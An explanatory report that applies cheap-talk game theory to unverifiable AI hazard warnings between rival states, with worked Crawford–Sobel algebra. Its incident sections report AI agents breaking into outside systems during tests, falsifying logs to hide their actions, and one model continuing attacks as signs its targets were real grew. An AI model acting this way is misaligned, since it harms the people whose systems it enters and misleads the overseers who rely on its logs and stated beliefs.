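# Cheap-Talk Models of Unverifiable Hazard Warnings Between Rival States

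## What a warning without proof is, and how talk can still inform

In a hazard warning between rival states, one government tells another about a danger, such as an outbreak, an accidental missile launch or a piece of software out of control. The receiving government often cannot check the warning before it must act, and the sender may benefit if the receiver reacts too strongly or too weakly. Cheap-talk models deal with messages of this kind. They are part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. Economists developed the models in the 1980s, and political scientists later used them to study diplomacy.

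Suppose officials in one capital phone their counterparts in a rival capital with a warning. They say an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, has escaped from a test at a company in their country and is breaking into hospital networks, some of them in the rival country. They advise the other side to take a long list of systems offline immediately. Any proof is in the company's server logs and the AI model itself, and the callers won't share either because both would reveal commercial and military secrets. The officials receiving the warning have an hour or two to decide. They notice that the list includes several of their own AI data centres, and that the callers would benefit if those were offline for a week.

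The case is invented, but specialists expect something like it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says a likely reason for a warning is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for such alerts. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has since said of the two countries that "our interests will not always coincide".

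### Proof, cost and talk

A job applicant can impress an employer by showing a licence whose number the employer looks up. This is *verifiable disclosure*, and it works because an applicant without a licence has nothing to show. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT teaching notes *Lecture 4*, explains that in cheap talk, unlike verifiable disclosure, the facts do not limit which messages a sender can send.

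She can also complete a hard degree. Even if the degree teaches her nothing the job needs, it tells the employer something about her, because a weaker candidate would find it too painful to finish. This is a *costly signal*, and a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture uses college as an example. Or she can simply say that she is good at the work. This is *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987) defines in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication".

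Governments have the same options. The callers could send the logs. They could shut down their own best data centre for a week in full view of the rival's satellites, which a government that had invented the story would be reluctant to do. Or they could make the call without doing either.

A message is cheap talk when its consequences for the sender, however large, come only through the receiver's reaction. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, illustrates the difference between cheap talk and costly signals with a $100 example. If a message costs the sender $100 to send, and the receiver draws a conclusion from the sender's willingness to pay, the message is a costly signal. If it costs nothing to send but leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender, it is still cheap talk, even though the sender loses the same amount.

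In the first hours of an emergency, states may have only unverified statements to go on. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that in China several agencies share oversight of AI. The government giving the warning may therefore not hold the proof itself. Logs can also be unreliable. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

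### The parts of the model

Every cheap-talk model has a *sender*, here the state that gives the warning, and a *receiver*, the state that decides how to act on it. The sender knows the *severity* of the hazard, and the receiver does not. The sender chooses a *message*. The receiver hears it and chooses a *precaution*, which can range from doing nothing, to disconnecting a few servers, to taking down a national network. The receiver wants the precaution to fit the severity, and each side knows what the other wants. Real senders are often unsure of the severity too, and real governments are often unsure of each other's motives, but the basic model leaves out both kinds of uncertainty.

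The models assume that the receiver of a warning revises its belief about the danger before deciding on precautions, and that it does so by Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising an estimate in the light of evidence. How much the warning changes that belief depends on how often the sender would give the same warning when there was no serious danger. Suppose there is a serious danger on 10 of 100 evenings, and the sender telephones a warning on all 10. If it also calls on 45 of the 90 harmless evenings, because it benefits from frightening its rival, a call means serious danger in 10 cases out of 55, or about 18%. If it calls on only 9 harmless evenings, a call means serious danger in 10 cases out of 19, or about 53%. If it calls every evening, the receiver's estimate stays at the original 10%.

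But the receiver cannot see the sender's habits, so it has to work out what a sender with those interests would do, while the sender works out how such a receiver would respond. Game theorists handle this circularity with the idea of an *equilibrium*, or more precisely a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a rule for the sender (what to say at each severity), a rule for the receiver (what to do after each message) and a set of beliefs. Neither side could do better by changing only its own rule, and the receiver's beliefs are those that Bayes' rule gives if the sender follows its rule. An equilibrium need not be what will happen. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that the term means only that a set of strategies meets certain technical conditions, and that some equilibria are not believable at all.

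### Babbling, and what keeps talk from it

Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the receiver ignores whatever the sender says. The sender then has no reason to match its words to the facts, and may as well talk at random or repeat itself. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture compares such a sender to a broken record, with the example of an adviser who says "cut interest rates" in good times and bad. The receiver is right to ignore a sender like this, and can ignore a surprising new message as well. Neither side can get out of this equilibrium alone, even by acting in good faith.

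Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but still think babbling is absurd when the two sides want the same thing. They argue that listeners who share the speaker's language start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Whether they believe it therefore depends on the speaker's interests. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a firm called Rayco is about to hire a woman called Sally. Rayco has a demanding job for an able person and an undemanding one for a less able person. Only Sally knows whether she is the more or less able type, and Rayco thinks the odds are even.

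In the first version, Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it. She therefore wants Rayco to know her true ability, and she does not need a degree or any other costly signal to prove it. She tells Rayco, and Rayco believes her. Full disclosure is an equilibrium because a mistake by Rayco would hurt Sally too. They could use any words, even "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as both knew the code.

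In the second version the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, so Sally wants the job whatever her ability. She would therefore always claim high ability, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim. Wolitzky's notes give a more extreme case, the zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. If the receiver could gain from a message, the sender would lose by sending it and would say something else. In every equilibrium of such a game, each side gets the same payoff as it would under babbling.

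Rival states facing a common danger are seldom in either position. A sender has a *shared stake* if it loses something itself when the rival's precaution does not fit the danger, for example because its own hospitals are at risk or because its economy would suffer if the rival panicked. It may also have a *rivalry gain*, a benefit from the rival's precaution whether or not the danger calls for it. The gain is negative if the sender would rather the rival did little. Both can appear in the same week. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Four days later, Bessent described a new agreement between the two presidents that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

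Even if rivalry gives the sender a small reason to exaggerate, its warnings can still inform the receiver if they report only broad grades of danger. If each message named an exact value, the receiver would discount it a little, the sender would expect this and exaggerate more, and so on until the messages were worthless. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument depends on messages being exact. When the receiver attends only to a few broad grades, a sender who wants to exaggerate slightly stays honest, because the next grade up overstates the danger by more than it wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) developed this idea into the field's standard model, in which messages must be vague to be believed.

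### How enemies can believe each other

Scholars of international relations were slow to use any of this, because many thought talk between adversaries was nearly hopeless. Trager quotes two of the most influential, Thomas Schelling and James Fearon. Schelling wrote that words are "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary", and Fearon, though careful not to overstate the point, doubted that cheap talk mattered much in international disputes. Their doubts are reasonable when a state threatens war unless its rival gives way, and the rival can only give way or stand firm. A bluffing state then loses nothing by making the same threat as a state that would fight, since it can always back down later. Every state therefore makes the threat, and the rival learns nothing from it. Trager proves that this also holds in his own model if the threatened state can do nothing useful to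 prepare.

He then changes that one assumption. Threatened states can also arm, mobilise, find new allies or strike first, and those reactions hurt the state that made the threat even if it never meant to fight. A state that cares little about the issue will not run that risk to bluff, but one that cares a great deal may, so the rival can learn something from the threat.

Trager's main example is an exchange from the autumn of 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and as gently as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It had not mobilised troops, spent money or publicly staked its reputation, and its reply was too noncommittal to be exposed as a bluff. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. In Trager's reading, both governments knew that even a veiled threat might push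 Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's enemy since the war of 1870–71. Russia took the message seriously, he argues, because Germany was willing to take that risk.

A worked example in the article shows how a threat that costs nothing to send can still inform. At the outset, the target thinks there is a 14% chance that the other state would fight over the issue, and the other state thinks there is a 34% chance that the target would arm and attack if threatened. That risk deters the other state from making a threat when it is less determined, so it threatens only 46% of the time. A threat raises the target's estimate from 14% to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero. The target gives way 66% of the time after a threat and never after silence.

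Trager also reports that such talk makes war less likely, with the probability falling from 14% to 4% in one of his simulations. This seems inconsistent with the example, where a threat is made 46% of the time and is met with an attack 34% of the time. Those figures imply war in nearly 16% of cases, slightly more than the 14% he gives for war without talk. The finding that threats convey information does not depend on this, but the article is weak support for the claim that they make war less likely.

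The mechanism also requires a moderate risk that the target will respond to a threat by arming. If the target is very likely to concede, every state threatens and the target learns nothing. If it is very likely to arm, even a state that intends to fight prefers to stay silent and attack before the target is prepared. Trager illustrates this with Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, where a warning would probably have led Iraq to ready its air defences and save the reactor. In the model, some wars happen only because a state that could have made a credible threat chose not to. Babbling is also always an equilibrium. Trager gives reasons to think the informative equilibrium is more sensible, but leaves it to historical case studies to determine which one governments actually play.

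The argument about threats applies only partly to hazard warnings. It applies best when the sender confesses to something. A government that admits its own AI agent is loose in a rival's hospitals invites retaliation, demands for inspection and perhaps a rush to build defences against it. The government is unlikely to take those risks if there is no hazard, so the rival has reason to take the warning seriously. The same risks may also persuade the government not to warn at all. A warning that blames somebody else, or that mainly asks the rival to stop doing something profitable, exposes the sender to much less, so the rival has less reason to believe it.

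Officials who send or receive such a warning face several practical questions. The receiver has to judge whether it can check any of the claim in time and whether the sender would also suffer if the receiver got it wrong. It also has to decide how far to discount the warning for the sender's motives, and at what point discounting becomes mere dislike of the source. The sender has to decide how to word the warning and how finely it can grade the danger before the grades stop meaning anything, given that its motive is known. Both have to consider how much a warning can still inform when its main request is that the rival slow its AI program down. Some arrangements can be made in advance, such as finding other observers to compare notes with, choosing a neutral party to carry the message, or setting a disclosure rule that the sender cannot drop once it knows the facts.

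## Sorting an emergency by who can check the warning and who shares the danger

The officials who answered the call about the hospital networks first have to work out what kind of warning they have. Three questions help, in this order:

1. Can the receiver check the claim, and how soon?
2. Would the same hazard hurt the sender too?
3. Does the sender want a stronger or a weaker response than the facts warrant?

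Checking a warning only helps if the receiver can finish before it has to act. A claim that takes four days to test is unverifiable for a government that has two hours, but not for one that has a month. If the receiver has time to check, it should, and the sender's motives hardly matter.

If there isn't time to check the warning, the receiver has to estimate the sender's shared stake. Asking whether the hazard would hurt the sender is quick but can mislead. An agent that attacks hospitals only in the sender's country hurts the sender badly, but the sender loses nothing if its rival ignores the warning. The stake is high when the hazard can come back, for example when harmful code that survives on the receiver's machines would reinfect the sender's. A warning carries almost no information if the sender has no such stake and would gain from the receiver's reaction, as with Sally when she wanted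 the better-paid job whatever her ability.

When the sender has a stake in the receiver's response, the receiver can infer from that interest which statements to discount. A sender that gains from the receiver's precautions has a reason to exaggerate, so its alarms deserve less trust and its reassurances more. The reverse is true of a sender that wants a muted response.

These questions are better asked about each claim in a warning than about the warning as a whole. The callers in the hospital case make at least two claims. The first is that an agent is inside the receiver's hospitals, which the hospitals' own technicians can start checking immediately. The second is that several AI data centres need to go offline. The receiver can't test that in an hour or two, and the shutdown would benefit the callers. The receiver can reasonably act on the hospital claim while leaving the data centres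 running and asking for more evidence.

While a check is under way, the receiver still has to decide what to do, and the best choice can depend heavily on the sender's reliability. Suppose, with invented figures, that disconnecting the hospitals costs $10 million a day and that an agent loose inside them would do $30 million of damage a day. In the earlier example, where the sender also phoned on half of all harmless evenings, a call meant serious danger 18% of the time. Staying connected would then cost about $5.5 million a day on average, less than disconnecting. If the sender phones on only one harmless evening in ten, the probability of serious danger rises to 53%, staying connected costs nearly $16 million a day on average, and the receiver should disconnect at once. Once the technicians report, the sender's reliability matters very little.

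### Seven types of AI emergency

The table applies the three questions to seven types of emergency. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers keep the weights of a *closed* model private and publish those of an *open-weight* model. The sorting is original and untested. It comes from cheap-talk theory and a handful of cases, and no dataset shows what share of emergencies falls in each row.

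| Emergency | Can the receiver check, and how soon? | Does the sender share the danger? | Which response does the sender want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters outside systems | The entry, within days, once it knows where to look; the full extent, only with the sender's logs | Only if the agent also threatens the sender's own systems | Weaker if the agent is its own, often stronger if not |
| Harmful code spreads across networks | Within hours or days, from copies on its own machines | Usually, because the code can cross back | Stronger on containment, weaker on blame |
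| An unreleased closed model has a dangerous capability | No, unless the sender gives access | Partly, if others will soon have the same capability | Stronger if it wants the rival to hold back, weaker if it fears demands to stop |
| An open-weight model has the same capability | Within days or weeks, by testing the model | Yes, because anyone can use it against either side | Stronger if the model is the rival's, weaker if it is the sender's |
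| A model shows signs of deception in training | No, and the sender may be unsure too | Yes, if both sides train similar models | Stronger if it wants the rival to slow down, weaker if it fears blame |
| Thieves take a model's weights | Rarely, until someone uses the copy | Yes if the thief threatens both sides, no if the receiver is the thief | Stronger on the hunt for the thief, weaker on the size of the loss |
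| AI finds a flaw in widely used software | Within hours or days, but the proof shows how to attack | Yes, while both sides run the flawed software | Weaker, or silence, if it would like to use the flaw itself |

Few entries in the last column are simple because the same type of emergency can give a sender opposite incentives. The incentive depends mostly on whose system caused the trouble and on what the sender asks the receiver to do.

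### How long checking took in 2026

Four cases from 2026 give real figures for how long checking takes. None involved a warning between rival states, so they are much better evidence about checking than about rivalry. In three, American companies found that their models had got into other organisations' systems, and in the fourth a British government body reported on its own tests.

In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on June 18. OpenAI held the records of what the agent had done but did not discover the entry until August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10, 84 days after the entry. OpenAI said it had spent the last 30 of those days "validating and investigating the facts",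 as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

Checking on the Australian side was much faster. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's email arrived before dawn on a Thursday, in a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency dealt with it. Staff began testing the claim on the Monday and confirmed on the Tuesday that the portal had a security flaw. The test took about two working days, but the answer came five days after the warning. The prime minister's office did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

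The agency had confirmed the flaw by testing its own server, but it also needed OpenAI's records to learn everything the agent had done there, and OpenAI's account changed. The email said the company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). OpenAI's later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. It also describes activity involving three other Australian bodies. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that OpenAI later added another, the New South Wales parks service. In one of these cases, which involved a health reporting system in Victoria, OpenAI couldn't say how far the access had been improper, because that depended on the receiving agency's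 own rules.

Two other AI companies, Anthropic and Google, had similar incidents in tests built by the same outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three, the earliest in April. Anthropic had the transcripts but searched them only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day, and contacted the affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

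Google's model Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it notified the AI companies concerned in late July, and Google confirmed the breaches on September 18, after a newspaper reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Anthropic had told Irregular about its own incidents on July 27, so Anthropic's search may have brought the other companies' incidents to light. Google says it contacted the affected companies, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* adds that it notified authorities. Google saw no need for a public announcement because it believed its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

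The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests new models, discovered its incident fastest. In August, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations between July 25 and July 28. AISI held the logs, and its security team received an alert on July 28. The institute stopped every run within an hour. It took hours and days more to review all 122 runs, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. The people affected included users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One of these users, who maintained a public software project, had already spotted malicious code from an agent and rejected it.

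Apart from AISI's, these incidents took weeks or months to come to light, mostly because nobody was looking. Once somebody knew where to look, the basic facts took between an hour and a few days to establish.

A cheap-talk model therefore often fits only the first hours or weeks of an incident, from the moment the warning arrives until the receiver's own staff have an answer. After that, the warning is more like the job applicant's licence number, which can be checked. The prospect of a check may also discourage the sender from lying earlier, since its rival could discover the lie within days. The sender may lie anyway if a few days of being believed are enough. The callers in the hospital case, for example, would gain from a week's outage at the data centres even if the truth then came out.

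Evidence can also disappear. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a harmful software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems ran it in about an hour before the library's security system automatically removed it. AISI and GitHub also cleaned up what the agents had left behind. Removal protects other users, but anyone who wants to examine the material later must rely on someone having kept a copy. A receiver should save what it finds on its own machines before it starts repairs.

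First accounts from the sender are unreliable too, even when the sender is trying to be accurate. Anthropic's July search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The corrections from OpenAI and Anthropic both made matters look worse than the first notices had. Companies that would prefer a muted response might well produce this pattern, but so would honest investigators who find more the longer they look, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the receiver does well to treat an early confession as a minimum. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, so more notices may follow. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry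 that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Claims that stay uncheckable

For some emergencies, waiting helps very little. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an unreleased model in an American laboratory can design a dangerous new virus. Beijing can't test this without access to the model, and testing it would reveal things that Washington wants to keep secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how working with a rival on AI safety may expose secrets, improve the rival's AI, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden entry point in shared infrastructure. It singles out tests for chemical, biological, radiological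 and nuclear dangers as a source of sensitive information. The paper is about joint research, but the proof behind a warning like Washington's would often be such a test.

Some safety information is easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. It is hard to think of an equally harmless way to prove that a secret model can design a virus.

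If the model has open weights, the receiver can download it and run its own tests, so both governments could examine an American claim about a Chinese open model. Finding the capability confirms the claim, but failing to find it is weaker evidence because the testers may not have known how to bring it out. A closed model can also become checkable if its developer publishes the weights, or the receiver may build a comparable model to test. Either could take months, which is too long when a warning calls for immediate action.

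Signs of deception are harder still, because the sender may not know what it has seen. AISI had its own logs and still couldn't be certain when the agents understood that they were acting on real people. Anthropic had the models as well as the logs, and changed its mind. In July it judged its incidents closer to an operational failure, because the test machines had internet access by mistake and the models kept writing in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. It later re-ran the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. One model, Mythos 5, kept attacking as the signs that its targets were real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It also examined the model's internal activity, but found only weak evidence on whether those statements were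 sincere.

A rival government with neither the model nor the transcripts could not do any of this work. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. A state would be very reluctant to give a rival the same access. The basic cheap-talk model also fits these warnings less well, because it assumes that the sender knows the severity, while a government that reports signs of deception is passing on a judgement that its own experts may reverse a month later.

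The evidence that model weights were stolen is mostly in the developer's own systems, so the receiver may be unable to confirm the theft until somebody uses the copy, and even then may not learn who took it. The receiver may also hear the warning as an accusation, since its own intelligence services are obvious suspects. If they did take the weights, the receiver knows more about the danger than the sender, whereas in cheap-talk models the sender usually knows more. If a criminal group took them, both governments have reason to want the thieves caught, which makes the warning easier to believe.

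A software flaw poses a different problem, because the details that let the receiver check the warning also let it exploit the flaw. The Medicare notice reported a flaw to the agency that could repair the server. A rival state given the same details about software used in both countries could repair its own machines and then attack the sender's. The sender can protect itself by making its own repairs first, but then it no longer shares the danger and has less reason to warn, and the receiver has been exposed for weeks without knowing it.

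For any type of emergency, checking a warning seldom reveals what the sender left out, even if the receiver can confirm everything in it.

### What experts would have governments report

Specialists have proposed several triggers for a US–China incident channel. The most detailed proposal is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote before the two governments agreed on a line. One of their arguments for a dedicated channel is that calls on the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice.

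Karson and Koh would limit the channel to dangers that both countries share. Their list covers malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state groups and unintended effects across borders. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow-developing problems and attacks clearly attributed to a state.

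This scope doesn't separate checkable warnings from uncheckable ones. It can cover agents that enter outside systems and code that spreads, which the receiver can check fairly soon, but also stolen weights, which the receiver usually can't check. Signs of deception in training and a dangerous capability in an unreleased model both fall outside, because neither is yet an event that endangers anyone. Such a capability in an open-weight model and a newly found software flaw also fall outside, although the receiver could test both within days or weeks. A government that wanted to warn its rival about any of these four would have to stretch the definition or use another route.

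The threshold matters as much as the categories. None of the four cases from 2026 seems to have needed an urgent, large-scale response. Kyle Chan's suggestion in VOA, that the two governments focus on serious physical or economic harm, would probably exclude them too. Paul Triolo's trigger, an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country, would cover breaches like those at Medicare and at the companies that Anthropic's and Google's models entered. (Triolo adds that both governments would first need rules that make companies report serious incidents to them.)

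A high threshold keeps the line free for real emergencies, but by the time the harm is serious the receiver may already know about it. A low threshold would produce more warnings, including many small ones that the receiver could check afterwards, so each government would gradually learn how accurate the other's reports are. Governments would also have to confess more often, which they dislike. For agents that enter systems in the other country, the low threshold looks better, because checking is fairly quick and the victims often notice nothing. Karson and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the channel working, and minor incidents would give the two sides something to exchange.

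In the same VOA report, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Karson and Koh draw a similar line when they exclude attacks by states. The distinction helps in deciding what to do later, but it is a poor test of whether to contact the other government. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its hospitals' systems may be unable to tell at first whether the agent escaped or somebody sent it, and a state that did send it would call it an accident. Sisson also says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both countries' leaders. That is a more practical trigger, because the receiver can often tell which of its systems an intruder has reached well before anyone knows who was responsible.

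## Calculating how much a rival's warning can say

The sender's shared stake with its rival and its gain from the rivalry limit how many grades of danger it can credibly report. Crawford and Sobel showed how to calculate this limit, which takes only school algebra. A sender with a slight motive to exaggerate can report four or five grades, but the number falls to none if the motive is strong.

### What the sender wants

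Suppose the callers in the hospital case list 100 systems of roughly equal importance. If the receiver knew everything the callers know, it would take some of them offline and leave the rest running. Let the severity θ be the share it would take offline, so that θ = 0.3 means 30 systems. Before the call, the receiver thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform distribution. The precaution a is the share of systems it actually disconnects. The receiver's payoff is

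−(a − θ)²

The loss grows with the square of the error, so an error of 20 systems is four times as bad as an error of 10. Disconnecting too many systems is as bad as disconnecting too few.

The sender's payoff has two parts:

−s(a − θ)² + ra

The term with s is the shared stake. When the precaution doesn't fit the danger, the sender loses as much as the receiver if s = 1, and 40% as much if s = 0.4. The term with r is the rivalry gain, which here grows with every system that goes offline.

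This application of the standard model to warnings, with s and r for the two motives, is original, and the values of s and r below are invented. The form of the payoff has a close precedent. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) gives a sender, such as a manager reporting to investors, a benefit from raising the receiver's belief and a squared penalty for misleading the receiver. The penalty can stand for common goals or joint ownership, much as s does here. If the sender is penalized only for misleading the receiver, and not for the lie itself, the model becomes a special case of Crawford and Sobel's.

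To find the sender's ideal precaution, consider a small increase in a. Each extra unit brings the sender r in rivalry gain and costs it 2s(a − θ) through a worse fit. The sender wants more precaution until the two are equal:

2s(a − θ) = r, so a = θ + r/(2s)

The sender's ideal precaution therefore exceeds the severity by the bias, b = r/(2s). With r = 0.2 and s = 1, the bias is 0.1, so the callers would like ten more systems offline than the danger justifies, whether it justifies 20 or 70. Doubling both r and s leaves b unchanged because b depends only on their ratio.

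Completing the square turns the sender's payoff into −s(a − θ − b)² plus terms that don't involve a. The sender therefore prefers whichever of two precautions is closer to θ + b.

### Where one grade ends and the next begins

Since the receiver wouldn't believe exact figures, suppose the sender sends one of two messages, "minor" if the severity is below some boundary t and "serious" otherwise. After "minor", the receiver knows only that the severity lies between 0 and t, and its best precaution is the midpoint, t/2. After "serious", its best precaution is the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + t)/2.

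A sender whose severity is exactly t must find the two messages equally good. If it preferred "serious", a sender just below the boundary would prefer it too, and would lie. The messages are equally good when the sender's ideal precaution, t + b, is halfway between the two precautions it can get:

t + b = ½[t/2 + (1 + t)/2], so t = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the receiver disconnects 15 systems after "minor" and 65 after "serious". At the boundary, the sender's payoff is 0.0075 with either warning. The calculation is −(0.15 − 0.3)² + 0.2 × 0.15 for "minor" and −(0.65 − 0.3)² + 0.2 × 0.65 for "serious".

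Now suppose the true severity is 0.2. The callers want 30 systems offline. If they tell the truth they get 15, and if they lie they get 65, which is much further from what they want, so they tell the truth.

The same reasoning works for more than two grades. Take a boundary t with a range of width w below it and a range of width w′ above it. The receiver's precautions are the midpoints, t − w/2 and t + w′/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (w′ − w)/4. This must equal t + b, so

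w′ = w + 4b

Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias.

The equilibrium also requires that no sender gain by skipping a grade, for example by calling a minor danger critical. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) shows this for payoffs of the same kind. The receiver takes more precautions at each higher grade, and the sender wants the level closest to its ideal, so if moving up one grade doesn't benefit the sender, neither does moving up two. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such partition equilibria exist. They replaced the proof but confirmed the theorem.

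### How many grades fit

All the ranges together must cover the scale from 0 to 1. If there are N of them and the lowest has width w, the widths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on. Adding them up gives

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The lowest range needs a width above zero, which is possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

Replacing b with r/(2s) turns this into a condition on the sender's motives, r < s/(N(N − 1)).

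| Grades the sender can report | Rivalry gain must be less than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 of the shared stake |
| 3 | 1/6 of the shared stake |
| 4 | 1/12 of the shared stake |
| 5 | 1/20 of the shared stake |

A warning from this sender can inform the receiver only if the rivalry gain, r, is less than half of s. Otherwise the only equilibrium is babbling, with a single range covering the whole scale from 0 to 1. The rivalry gain must be very small for warnings to have more than a few grades, and only a sender with no rivalry gain can report exact figures.

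The receiver's expected loss follows from the widths of the ranges. When the severity is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w and the receiver chooses the midpoint, the average squared error is w²/12. The severity falls in that range with probability w, so the range contributes w³/12 to the expected loss. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula.

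The next table keeps the rivalry gain at 0.2 and raises the shared stake.

| Shared stake s | Bias b | Ranges the sender can report | Receiver's precautions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | None (babbling) | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0–0.3 and 0.3–1 | 0.15 and 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0–0.1, 0.1–0.3, 0.3–0.6 and 0.6–1 | 0.05, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.8 | 0.008 |

The square root of the expected loss gives a typical error in systems. With babbling, the receiver disconnects 50 systems whatever the callers say, and is typically wrong by about 29. With only two grades, "minor" and "serious", the typical error falls to about 18 and the expected loss falls by more than half. With four grades, the typical error falls to about 9.

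The sender also benefits from more grades. In every one of these equilibria, the receiver disconnects 50 systems on average, because it allows for the sender's motive when it interprets each message. The sender's average rivalry gain is therefore always r/2, or 0.1 in these examples, however hard it tries to exaggerate. But its loss from badly fitting precautions falls as the number of grades rises. With s = 1, its expected payoff is 0.017 under babbling and 0.069 with two grades, and it would be 0.1 if the sender could make the receiver believe exact figures. This is an instance of Crawford and Sobel's finding that, under some further assumptions, both sides do best with the largest possible number of ranges.

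That finding applies before the sender learns the severity. Once it knows the severity, it may prefer to be ignored. At a severity of 0.3, the callers with s = 1 want 40 systems offline. They can get 15 or 65 by speaking, but a receiver that ignored them would disconnect 50, which is closer to what they want. A sender can therefore have good reason to commit to a disclosure rule before it learns the severity.

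### Why alarms and reassurances differ in precision

A sender that wants a strong response is least precise about the most severe hazards. With s = 4, the lowest grade covers a range of 10 systems, while the highest, "critical", covers a range of 40, from 60 systems to all 100. The receiver would most like detail in that top range. Each range has to be wider than the one below because the sender is always tempted to report the next grade up, and is deterred only if that grade would bring a response well above what it wants.

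The difference is greatest when the sender is close to the babbling limit. With r = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the bias is 0.2 and the boundary between the two grades is 0.1. After "serious", the receiver disconnects 55 systems, barely more than the 50 it would have disconnected without a call. After "minor", it disconnects five. An alarm from such a sender therefore gives the receiver almost no information, while a reassurance, which comes in only a tenth of cases, is very informative.

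If the sender wants a muted response, r and b are negative and the pattern reverses. With r = −0.2 and s = 4, the four ranges have widths 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from the bottom up. The top grade means that at least 90 of the 100 systems need to go offline. The lowest covers anything from no danger to a hazard that justifies disconnecting 40. A government that fears retaliation when it admits its own agent has escaped probably wants a muted response. Its rival should take "critical" almost literally. If the government says matters are under control, the rival should still disconnect about 20 systems.

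Because r can differ from claim to claim, a single call may contain both patterns. Callers who want the rival's data centres offline and want to avoid blame for the agent will be vague when they say the threat to the data centres is grave, and also when they say their own company's part is small.

### Whether a spreading danger gives rivals a common interest

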